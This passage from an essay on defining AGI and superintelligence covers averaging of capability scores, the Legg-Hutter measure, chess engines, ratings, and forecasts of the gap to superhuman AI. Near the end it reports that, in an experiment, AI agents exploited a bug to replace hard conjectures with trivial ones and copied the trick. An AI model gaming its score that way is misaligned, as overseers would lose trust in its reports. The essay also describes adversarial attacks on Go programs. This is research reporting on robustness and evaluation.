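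Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the mean lets strengths offset failures that would cripple a real mind. He recalculates the scores with a family of averages that penalise unevenness to different degrees. For System A, the ordinary mean is 55, the geometric mean about 32, the harmonic mean about 18, and the minimum, which is the limiting case, 10. For System B, all four are 55. His summary score averages the results across the range from the harmonic to the ordinary mean. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with an ordinary mean of 58%, and the older GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with 27%. Fourati's 58% for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.

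The objection is sound, but the 24% figure is less reliable than it looks. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number and gets 16%. A replacement a thousand times larger would still be negligible as a score, but it would double the geometric mean to about 32%. How much a weakness should count also depends on the work. Poor long-term memory would hamper almost any long project, but a poor sense of rhythm would rarely matter outside music.

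More recent systems seem to be uneven in similar ways. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the capabilities of several AI systems across eight dimensions. The systems differ in overall level but have much the same strengths. Language, factual memory and social cognition are among the strongest dimensions, while planning actions and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) are among the weakest.

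### Where superintelligence begins

Bostrom's 2014 definition requires greatly exceeding humans in virtually all domains of interest but, in the passage that Erler and Müller quote, he leaves open how such an intellect would work and whether it would be conscious. In the same book he distinguishes three forms it could take:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
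- **Collective superintelligence** is made up of many lesser intellects whose combined performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing group or mind.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Only quality superintelligence requires any single mind to think better than people do. Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded companies and the scientific community, but a sufficiently capable organisation could qualify as a collective superintelligence, although today's organisations still fall short.

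The 2023 grid sets a lower requirement for superintelligence. A general system qualifies if it outperforms every individual human on most tasks, even by a narrow margin. A percentile score would not distinguish a narrow margin from a wide one anyway, because any system that beats the best human scores 100.

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so across virtually all tasks of human interest. It should also be at least ten times as fast. The experts have only the technology of 2010, which prevents them from building an ASI to solve the problem. AlphaFold and AlphaGo do not qualify, however well they perform, because each works in a single domain.

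Nobody could run this comparison, since it would mean hiring a large corporation's worth of experts for a decade for each problem. Genewein and colleagues offer it as an informal description, and it shows well enough how far apart the definitions are. A system that slightly outperformed the best human at everything would be a superintelligence on the 2023 grid but not by Bostrom's definition, and it could fall far short of DeepMind's 2026 standard. Genewein and colleagues also considered an even higher standard, which a system would meet if adding a large group of humans to it made virtually no difference to its performance.

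### The Legg-Hutter measure

All of these definitions compare machines with people. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the authors of DeepMind's 2026 paper, proposed a measure that does not. They score an agent by its average success across every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning the rules of a world and the rewards available in it. V(π, μ) is the total reward we expect the agent to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts for 1/1,024 as much.

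For example, suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of three bits and five bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that collected the full reward in the simpler environment and nothing in the other would score 0.125. An agent that collected half the reward in the simpler environment and all of it in the other would score about 0.094.

Υ measures intelligence on a continuum, as a single number that can rise by small amounts, and nothing special happens to it at the human level. Genewein and colleagues rely on this when they leave the borders of AGI and ASI vague, because what matters for their purposes is that the two are far apart on the scale. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is at the top. Other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, but none can get a higher weighted average over all environments.

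The continuum comes partly from averaging. Υ is a weighted mean, so agents with profiles as different as A's and B's could have the same score. Genewein and colleagues accept that the capabilities of real systems may be jagged and advance unevenly, even though the theoretical measure is smooth.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly. To know K(μ), we would have to be sure that no program shorter than the one we have generates the same environment. We could try running all the shorter programs, but some would never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones. Researchers can write algorithms that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing power to keep improving steadily.

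The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length. Changing the language shifts program lengths by at most a fixed amount. Theorists often ignore this shift, but even ten bits for some environments could change which of two agents scores higher. Simple environments are also not necessarily the ones people care about. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could count only tasks of human interest, but this would bring back the problem of choosing the tasks. Neither a typical person nor any chatbot has a known Υ score, so the measure can support the idea of a continuum, but we cannot use it to place a given system on that continuum.

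### Hard cases

A system could perform at expert level in every field without outperforming any expert in their own field. On the 2023 grid, it would count as an Expert or Exceptional AGI, depending on how good the experts are, but not as a superintelligence, even though no person is an expert in every field. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude such a system from their human-level standard, calling it a superhuman aggregate of many people's knowledge and skills. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

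I expect the difference to show up in tasks that cross fields. Designing a vaccine trial requires virology, statistics and law, and the system could beat any individual at it while only equalling a good team. Whether it counts as superhuman at the task therefore depends on whether we compare it with one person or with the best people for each part of the job.

A system might match the median human at most cognitive tasks but run at a hundred times human speed. Bostrom would call it a speed superintelligence if a hundredfold counts as "much faster". Its place on the grid depends on whether the tests have time limits. In a two-hour exam, the system gets the equivalent of 200 hours of thought, which would raise its percentile on many questions. Without a time limit, it remains at the median. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends on hardware and network connections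 as well as on thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed one of their ten domains, so full marks for speed would have raised GPT-5's score only from 57% to 64%.

Speed helps more with some work than with other work. The fast system could translate far more pages a day than any human, at ordinary quality. But a median chess player with a hundred times as long to think would probably still lose to the world champion, and a biologist who thinks faster must still wait for cells to grow. The system would also fall far short of DeepMind's 2026 bar, which expects an ASI to outdo ten years of work by ten thousand experts in no more than a year. Those experts would put in 100,000 years of labour, while the fast system would do only 100 years' worth in its year, and not at expert level.

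A million copies running at normal speed would do a million years' worth of work in a year, ten times what the experts did over their decade. That is enough labour, but its quality may still be an obstacle. The copies could check ten million documents quickly by dividing them up. But if the task is to find a proof that the median person could not find in a lifetime, adding more median minds may not help much, especially if they are identical and tend to make the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much more intelligent a uniform group of AI systems can become than its members.

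The grid doesn't specify whether to rate one copy or all of them together. Each copy is a Competent AGI, while the million together might be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Genewein and colleagues do allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, which is one reason they compare it with large groups of experts. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to the step from AGI to ASI. That seems right for work the copies can divide among themselves, but DeepMind's standard covers virtually all tasks, including those that depend on one very good idea.

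## Chess engines: superhuman play without general ability

The Levels of AGI grid lists the chess engine Stockfish as both superhuman and narrow. A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. It can be both because every step in its process relies on the rules of chess and requires no knowledge of anything else.

### How an engine chooses a move

An engine generates every legal move in the current position, then every legal reply to each, and so on. The resulting set of branching positions, called a game tree, grows quickly. If each side always had 30 legal moves, there would be 900 positions after one move by each player and 729 million after three by each. An engine cannot follow the tree to the end of the game from most positions, so it stops at some depth and estimates how good the positions there are.

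The estimate comes from an evaluation function. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the one in Stockfish as it was then. People chose a list of features, such as the pieces on the board, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. The engine gives each feature φ a weight w and adds up the results:

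v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

With made-up weights, a player who is a knight ahead (+3) and two pawns behind (−2), with an exposed king (−0.4), would score +0.6. Such a sum is misleading in the middle of an exchange, for example when a queen has just captured a pawn and the opponent can take the queen next. The engine therefore plays out pending captures before it evaluates a position.

It then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with much less work. Suppose the engine has found that move A leads to an evaluation of +1. It turns to move B and finds that one of the opponent's replies leads to −2. B is then worth at most −2, so the engine can reject it without looking at the other replies. If the engine always looked at the best moves first, it would need to evaluate only about 54,000 of the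 729 million positions, so much of the work on engines has gone into guessing which moves to look at first.

Today's Stockfish still searches this way but evaluates positions with a neural network, a function whose many adjustable numbers are set automatically during training. According to *Chess & Artificial Intelligence*, an online history, the change came with Stockfish 12 and made the engine stronger than ever. The network is called "efficiently updatable" because one move changes only a few squares, so the program can adjust its previous calculation instead of starting again. This keeps the search fast. Programmers no longer have to define king safety by hand, but the network still only scores chess positions.

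### One method, three separate players

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess without any human games or advice. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a prediction of the result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves it has not yet tried often. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move that the search tried most.

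The network starts with random numbers and learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the numbers, θ, to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game and π records how often the search tried each move. The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search favoured. The third, scaled by a constant c, discourages extreme values of θ. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network better moves to imitate.

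After nine hours and 44 million games of training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search suits neural networks because it averages many evaluations, so errors tend to cancel out, whereas Stockfish's alpha-beta search can carry a single large error back to the root of the tree. Stockfish later succeeded with a neural evaluation, which suggests that alpha-beta search can work with neural networks despite this problem.

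The same method also produced programs that beat the leading programs at Go and at shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The training method is general in this sense, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. The chess network's input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids that record where the pieces are and details such as the right to castle, and its output covers 4,672 conceivable chess moves. A Go board has 19 by 19 points, and the chess network has no output for placing a stone. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, confirms that a network trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well.

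The rules of the game also fix the goal. AlphaZero's training rewards only winning, so it would never lead the program to play badly on purpose to encourage a child. The method is also limited because its search needs exact rules to work out the position after each move, and its training needs a definite result at the end of each game.

The claim that "AlphaZero is general" could refer to the method or to a trained network, and a forecaster should ask which is meant. A general method could produce superhuman programs for hundreds of tasks in quick succession, each of which might be useless at the other tasks.

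### What a chess rating measures

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings, which go up when a player does better than expected and down when a player does worse. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, give the standard formula for the average score that a player rated R can expect against an opponent rated R′:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

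AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the best engine's rating in July 2020 as 3558 and the highest human rating ever recorded, Magnus Carlsen's in 2014, as 2882. The difference is 676 points, so the engine's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−1.69)) ≈ 0.98.

In a 100-game match, the engine would expect about 98 points, for example from 96 wins and 4 draws.

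The formula can also convert a score into a rating lead. AlphaZero's 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish correspond to a lead of about 100 rating points. Deep Blue's 3½ to 2½ win over Kasparov in 1997 corresponds to a lead of about 58 points, but with only six games, the margin of error is around 200 points or more in each direction. AI Impacts therefore warns that the match did not show Deep Blue to be the stronger player overall, and prefers to date superhuman chess to 2006, when the top engine rating passed the top human one. Its other page, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates it to the 1997 match. Either date is defensible, depending on whether winning one match is enough to count as superhuman.

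The formula makes comparisons between engines and people look more exact than they are. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change the formula's predictions. The Swedish association behind the 3558 figure rates engines by playing them against one another, while people earn their ratings mostly against people. Unless engines and people play each other often, the two scales can drift apart. The 0.98 figure is therefore a rough estimate, though nobody doubts that the engine would win.

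Engine ratings have continued to rise. Chessdom's *New record* reports a rating of 3707 for Stockfish on the Top Chess Engine Championship's list, after 260 games against engines that averaged 3625. The formula gives an engine with that rating an expected score of 0.99 against a 2882-rated human. The extra 149 points add only about one point per hundred games. Some of the increase may not be real, since the two engine ratings come from different lists.

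Chess ratings may also have a ceiling. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* expresses doubt that any player or program will get much beyond 4000. One reason to agree is that many experts believe perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, an engine close to perfection would draw nearly all its games even against a perfect player, whose rating could then be only slightly higher.

### What people inferred from chess

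Long before computers, people treated skill at chess as evidence of a mind. The first famous chess machine, built in 1769, was a hoax with a human player hidden inside. When Alan Turing and Claude Shannon took up computer chess around 1950, they wanted to learn about thinking in general. According to a history quoted by AI Impacts, Shannon admitted that computer chess had no practical importance but hoped it would serve as "a wedge in attacking other problems".

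Deep Blue first played Kasparov in 1996, winning the first game but losing the match 4–2. According to the Internet Chess Club (2025), that one win started a debate about whether machines could surpass the human intellect. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov said he had sometimes seen deep intelligence and creativity in its moves, and he suggested that human players had intervened. He inferred from the good moves that a person was behind them, much as the audiences of 1769 might have done.

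The inference that a chess champion must be intelligent in general goes roughly like this:

1. People who play chess very well tend to have high general intelligence.
2. This machine plays chess very well.
3. So this machine probably has high general intelligence.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because the first premise is about people. One reader of AISafety.info's introduction to AI risk pointed out that computers have played chess at grandmaster level since the 1990s, when nothing like human-level AI existed.

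In people, chess skill correlates with other abilities, presumably because a person learns chess with the same memory, attention and planning that she uses for other things. An engine's skill comes instead from examining millions of positions a second with a well-tuned evaluation function, and neither the search nor the function helps with other tasks, such as writing a letter.

Some invented numbers show what happens to the evidence when the cause changes. Say that one person in ten has exceptional general ability, and that such people are five times as likely as others to become strong chess players. The share of strong players who have exceptional general ability is then

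(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 36%.

Chess skill is evidence of general ability only where general ability makes chess skill more likely. If people with high general ability are five times as likely as others to play strong chess, learning that someone plays strong chess raises the probability that they have high general ability from 10% to 36%. But if machines without general ability are just as likely to play well as machines with it, learning that a machine plays well doesn't change the probability that it has general ability.

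Before Deep Blue, it was more reasonable than it looks now to infer that strong chess required general ability, because every strong player known at the time was a human with a wide range of other abilities. Engines showed that the game does not require them. An engine may even judge some positions less accurately than a grandmaster does and still win, because its search makes up for the weakness.

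Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* still describes chess as a domain where "superhuman intelligence" has existed for decades. That is true if the phrase means skill at chess, but misleading if readers take it to mean superintelligence.

### Language models at the chessboard

Most of the best language models played chess badly in 2025, which suggests that general ability does not automatically bring chess skill. Kolasani and colleagues had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that picked its moves at random. Although the models could ask for a list of legal moves at any time, those without special training in step-by-step reasoning won only 0.7% of their games on average, and about 72% of their games ended because they failed to follow the instructions for making a move. Reasoning models won 45% on average, and only one, OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting, won every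 game.

Kolasani and colleagues then matched the better models against an engine with adjustable strength. The best model, o3 at its low setting, earned a rating of about 758 on Chess.com's scale, slightly above the site's average user.

By February 2026 newer models had overtaken o3. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament on Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for AI competitions, in which each pair of models played 40 games of chess. Models received the position and the moves so far but no list of legal moves, and a model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts. Most of the models also played poker, scored by the average number of big blinds (a compulsory bet) won per 100 hands.

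| Model | Chess rating | Poker score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +47 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10 |

The organisers set the weakest model's chess rating to zero and measured the rest from there, so these ratings cannot be compared with human ratings or with o3's 758. The differences between the ratings are still meaningful. Gemini 3 Pro's 392-point lead over GPT-5.2 corresponds to an expected score of about 0.91 per game.

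The weaker models often tried illegal moves. DeepSeek V3.2 consistently needed more than five retries a game, while the Gemini models averaged fewer than one retry per five games. A common error was leaving the king in check. Errors became more frequent later in the game, probably in part because the models had memorised standard openings. *ChessQA* (2025) describes related tests in which models fail to work out the position from a list of moves. An engine cannot make this kind of mistake, since its programmers gave it the rules.

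Skills go together to some extent in language models, which learn many tasks from the same data. The models that Kolasani and colleagues tested generally played better chess if they were better at reasoning. But skill at one game was a poor guide even to skill at another. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess but lost money at poker, and Claude Opus 4.5 did nearly the reverse.

This kind of network can play chess well if it is trained to. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a version of Meta's Llama language model reached an estimated rating of 2630, which is grandmaster level, after training on chess. The same paper cites an estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and generally weaker model than o3. That rating is higher than o3's, but the difference may be due as much to the tests as to the models. The opponents and the way of presenting the game differed, and Kolasani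 and colleagues found that results varied widely with the format. Companies have released stronger general models since February 2026, including Astra, and these may play much better.

The tournament did not allow models to use other software. A model that could run Stockfish would only have to send it each position and copy its move, and together they would play superhuman chess. Whether a general system is superhuman at chess therefore depends on what tools it has, and comparisons with people depend on tools in the same way.

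### A superhuman Go program that loses to a trick

A program that beats the best humans in ordinary play can still lose to some opponents. The clearest evidence comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), which describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the network's weights.

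The adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then to capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture. With enough search to be clearly superhuman, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search helped, but at 10 million search steps a move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

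The adversary scored 97.3% against KataGo, but it was not good at Go, and amateurs could beat it. A single rating per player cannot describe these results. By the Elo formula, the adversary's score would put it about 620 points above KataGo. An amateur who beat the adversary would have to be rated higher still, and so should easily beat KataGo, which beats professionals. An Elo rating summarises a player's results against its usual opponents, so it can be a very poor guide to results against an unusual one.

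A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional virtually unbeatable.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others, and found new attacks that beat all three. The other two defences were nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and a different kind of neural network.

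| Version of KataGo | Attack | Search steps per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | First ring attack | 32 | 0% (50 games) |
| Same version | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| More such training, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| More such training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
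| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The first ring attack stopped working once KataGo trained against it, but small variations worked again. The 81% attack needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program. The variations look much the same to a human player and are about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

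It is reasonable to doubt the attacker's win rates, because it practised for so long against an opponent that could not learn between games, and a world champion might also have exploitable habits under the same conditions. But this does not explain why KataGo keeps losing to a trap that even novices can easily learn to avoid. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so their results do not show that Stockfish has a similar weakness.

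KataGo is still superhuman at ordinary Go, but anyone who claims that a system is "better than the best human" at some task should specify whether this holds against opponents who are looking for weaknesses. This matters little to a student who uses KataGo to study, but a great deal to a bank whose superhuman fraud detector faces criminals who can keep trying to evade it.

### Where the comparison with chess stops

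Chess is unusually easy for a machine to practise. Its rules are exact, so a program can work out what follows from any move, and the result of a game is beyond dispute. A program can also play very quickly. AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, or more than 1,300 a second. A vaccine trial, by contrast, might take years to produce a result, which might still be open to argument. How quickly AlphaZero became superhuman is therefore poor evidence about how soon AI will be superhuman at medicine or diplomacy. It is better evidence about work that a computer can check automatically, such as some programming and formal mathematics.

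Chess engines prove that superhuman skill can exist without general ability, but not that it will in every field. Running a company requires persuading customers, reading contracts and doing many other things that chess does not. A machine that was superhuman at running companies would need many of the abilities that Stockfish lacks, so superhuman performance at that single "task" would be good evidence of general ability.

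## Whether human-level AI would soon become superhuman

Chess engines kept improving after they reached the level of an average player, and then of the world champion. Many researchers expect human-level AI to keep improving too, and some expect superintelligence to follow almost immediately. If they are right, confusing a forecast of one with a forecast of the other would matter little. They argue that the first AGI will already exceed people at many tasks, and that its owners could copy it, speed it up and pool what the copies learn. If the copies were put to work on AI research, they would build better AI, which would do better research, and they argue that this would lead to superintelligence within months.

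### How long AI took to pass people at single tasks

So far there is a track record only for single tasks, not for general ability. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, from a program rated around 800 in 1957 to the engine Rybka in 2006, which reached 2902 when the best human rating was Kasparov's 2851. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates about 38 years for draughts, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that Go took more than 30. For the video game StarCraft, AI Impacts (2020) gives about twenty years from beginner to high professional level.

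Some of these dates are uncertain. AI Impacts could not trace the source of the 800 rating. Its only evidence that the 1956 draughts program reached beginner level is a reported rise in IBM's share price after shareholders saw the program. The program Chinook became draughts champion in 1994 when its opponent, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness after six draws, and it never beat him. But even if each figure were ten years too high, the passage would still have taken about ten years in StarCraft and more than twenty in each of the board games.

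AI crossed the human range much faster in recognising photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that AI took three years, from 2012 to 2015, to go from an untrained person's level to a trained person's. The test allows five guesses at what a photograph shows. The untrained standard comes from five people, AI Impacts researchers and their friends, who got between 74% and 89% right. The trained standard is the better of two annotators, who had studied the categories and got about 95% right. These baselines come from very few people, but better ones would probably not raise the estimate from three years to thirty. The best program of 2010 scored 72%, below all five untrained people, and by 2015 a program had beaten the annotator.

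The best chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, so progress neither stalled nor sped up sharply when they passed the best humans. At 43 points a year, going from 1500, an average player's rating, to Kasparov's takes about 31 years. This part of the chess record most resembles the gap between human-level and superhuman AI, because human-level AI starts from a typical person's ability, not a beginner's.

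### Whether the human range is small

Yudkowsky thinks such comparisons make the human range look much wider than it is. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein on a line. The two humans are almost together near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. He puts them so close because they have nearly the same brain, which makes the distance between them "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Bostrom has made the same point. If AI moves along this line at a steady pace, it should pass from the least capable human to the most capable almost at once.

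AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* calls this reasoning wrong. A machine with one broken part is almost identical to a working one, but that doesn't make the working machine easy to design or improve. *The range of human intelligence*, also from AI Impacts, applies this to people. Every generation acquires some harmful mutations, so we should expect human ability to vary a good deal no matter how hard it is to build a better brain. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain often has much the same architecture as a living person's, but nobody would conclude that an AI at the level of a brain-dead person is nearly at the level of a living one.

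Human performance varies a lot. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. It also cites a mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero while one scored 100. It's unclear how much of this variation comes from general ability and how much from training.

The two sides partly measure different things. Yudkowsky compares brain designs, while a forecaster needs to know how much research it takes to get from one level of performance to another. For this, the record of AI progress on single tasks is better evidence, although AI Impacts concedes that the record comes mostly from board games and that general intelligence may behave differently.

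AlphaZero offers some support for Yudkowsky, since it went from random moves to superhuman chess in hours of training. The decades in the chess record reflect how long people took to find good methods and build fast enough computers. Once researchers had a method that worked at every level of skill, the human range was no obstacle. The length of the gap therefore depends a great deal on whether the method that first produces human-level AI keeps working above that level or researchers have to find another.

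### The faster passages of 2025 and 2026

AI has recently progressed much faster than it did in chess or Go. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that AI now reaches top scores within months on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years. On ARC-AGI-2, models went from 3% to above the average test-taker in about nine months. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, tracks the length of task AI can do, measured by how long a person would need. It reports a rise from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026, which is more than ten doublings in about four years.

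These figures somewhat overstate the contrast with chess. People who design a new benchmark choose problems that current models only just fail, so the time to saturation covers only the last part of the progress, whereas AI Impacts counted chess from the first complete program. Task length is also different from skill. An assistant who can work alone for twelve hours instead of one is much more useful, but may not be a better scientist.

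Even so, thirty or fifty years now seems a poor guess for how long AI will take to go from the level of a typical person to that of the best people at tasks language models are learning. A few years would fit the recent evidence better. That evidence doesn't suggest a few weeks, except perhaps for tasks on which AI is already close to the best people. The same models are also improving at many tasks at once, which no chess engine did.

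### What the first AGI would bring with it

The first AGI will very likely exceed people at many tasks, as current models already do. But this shortens the gap between human-level and superhuman AI less than one might think, because it depends on the tasks where the first AGI is only as good as a typical person. Those will tend to be the tasks on which AI has improved most slowly.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. They can take in and produce information faster, think faster, hold more in memory, move from one computer to another, make exact copies of themselves, and share what they learn directly. People can't do the last two. A company that trains one excellent AI system can run thousands of copies as soon as it has enough computers. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that this will raise the effective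 workforces of the leading AI labs from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

Identical copies of a neural network can share what they learn directly, by averaging the adjustments that training makes to their numbers, so that each copy learns from what all of them did. This has limits, because a record of what others did can be misleading. For example, a system that studies hospital records may find that patients who received a drug died more often, only because doctors gave it to the sickest patients. A system that chose the treatments itself could find out what the drug does, but it would have to wait for the patients to respond.

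This part of the argument seems sound for the amount of work AI could do, but a thousand copies of a mediocre planner might not produce a better plan than one copy would.

### DeepMind's four routes

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which developers could get from AGI to superintelligence.

| Route | What would happen | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers train and run larger models with more computing power and data | Whether greater scale keeps producing new abilities |
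| New paradigms | Researchers find methods very different from today's | Breakthroughs are unpredictable |
| Collectives | Many AGIs work together, in something like a company or a market | How much more capable a group can be than its members |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI | Whether progress explodes or soon fizzles out |

Developers can pursue all four at once, and progress on one may help the others. AI systems can improve recursively without rewriting their own code, for example by writing proofs, tools and worked solutions from which the next model learns. Groups of AI systems can save effort by specialising and use the savings to grow.

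The paper also lists seven frictions. Developers may run out of good training data, or of money, chips and energy. Neural networks trained with today's methods may not be enough. Research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Governments or the public may decide to slow AI down. Genewein and colleagues call the other two the abstraction barrier and the evaluation problem. They think each friction might be a hard limit or only a nuisance, and they suggest a possible remedy for each. For example, AI systems could generate training data in simulations once human writing runs out.

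How much a friction lengthens the gap between human-level and superhuman AI depends on when it occurs. A data shortage that delayed human-level AI by ten years would not lengthen the gap if researchers had solved it by then. The important frictions for the gap are those that get worse around the human level, and the abstraction barrier and the evaluation problem look like the best candidates.

The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that an AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only pre-Newtonian science. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but no human of that period could have done it either, because it took centuries of new mathematics and better instruments. The example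 is therefore better evidence that discovery requires experiments than that machines can't form new concepts. If the barrier is real, individual systems might level off near the human level, although large groups of them could still go well beyond it.

Evaluation is a problem because training needs a score, and scores become harder to obtain once people can no longer judge the work. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. Training on a score that rewards such tricks would make a system better at cheating rather than at mathematics.

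A chess engine's results are easy to score because the rules determine who has won, but in long-range planning, good and bad decisions may look alike for years. Since superintelligence requires nearly all abilities, the abilities that are hardest to score could determine when it arrives.

### Eleven times more computing power a year

Fast growth in computing power is one of the main reasons to expect a short gap. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly factors:

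1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25.

Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, and companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard to about a third of the previous year's amount. Multiplied together, these factors give yearly growth of about 11 times in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10 because all three factors are uncertain. At that rate, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten.

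Spending growth is the factor least likely to last, since growing 2.5-fold every year for ten years would multiply spending by about 9,500. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year.

But eleven times as much computing power does not make a system eleven times as capable. A chess program that examined every line of play, with 30 legal moves in each position, would need 30 times as much computing power to look one move further ahead. Eleven times as much would not be enough. Real engines do better because they search selectively, and much of AI progress has likewise come from using computing power more cleverly.

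For general ability, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. An 11.25-fold increase then adds

6.5 × ln(11.25) ≈ 16 points.

On this estimate, effective compute can grow exponentially while the index rises by the same 16 points each year. That is about the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which is large in practice. But nobody knows how many such steps separate human-level AI from superintelligence, and a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability. Sixteen more points might turn an assistant into a first-rate scientist or make it slightly quicker at work it already did well.

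Faster growth in effective compute may also help explain why recent passages have been so much shorter than the one in chess. A chess program would have taken 31 years to go from average player to champion. Over that time, hardware improving 1.5-fold a year would provide about 290,000 times as much computing power per dollar. Effective compute growing 11.25-fold a year would increase by the same factor in a little over five years. Chess programmers also benefited from better algorithms and bigger budgets, so the same progress would probably take longer than five years now. General ability may need much more or much less effective compute than chess did.

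### How strong the feedback loop is

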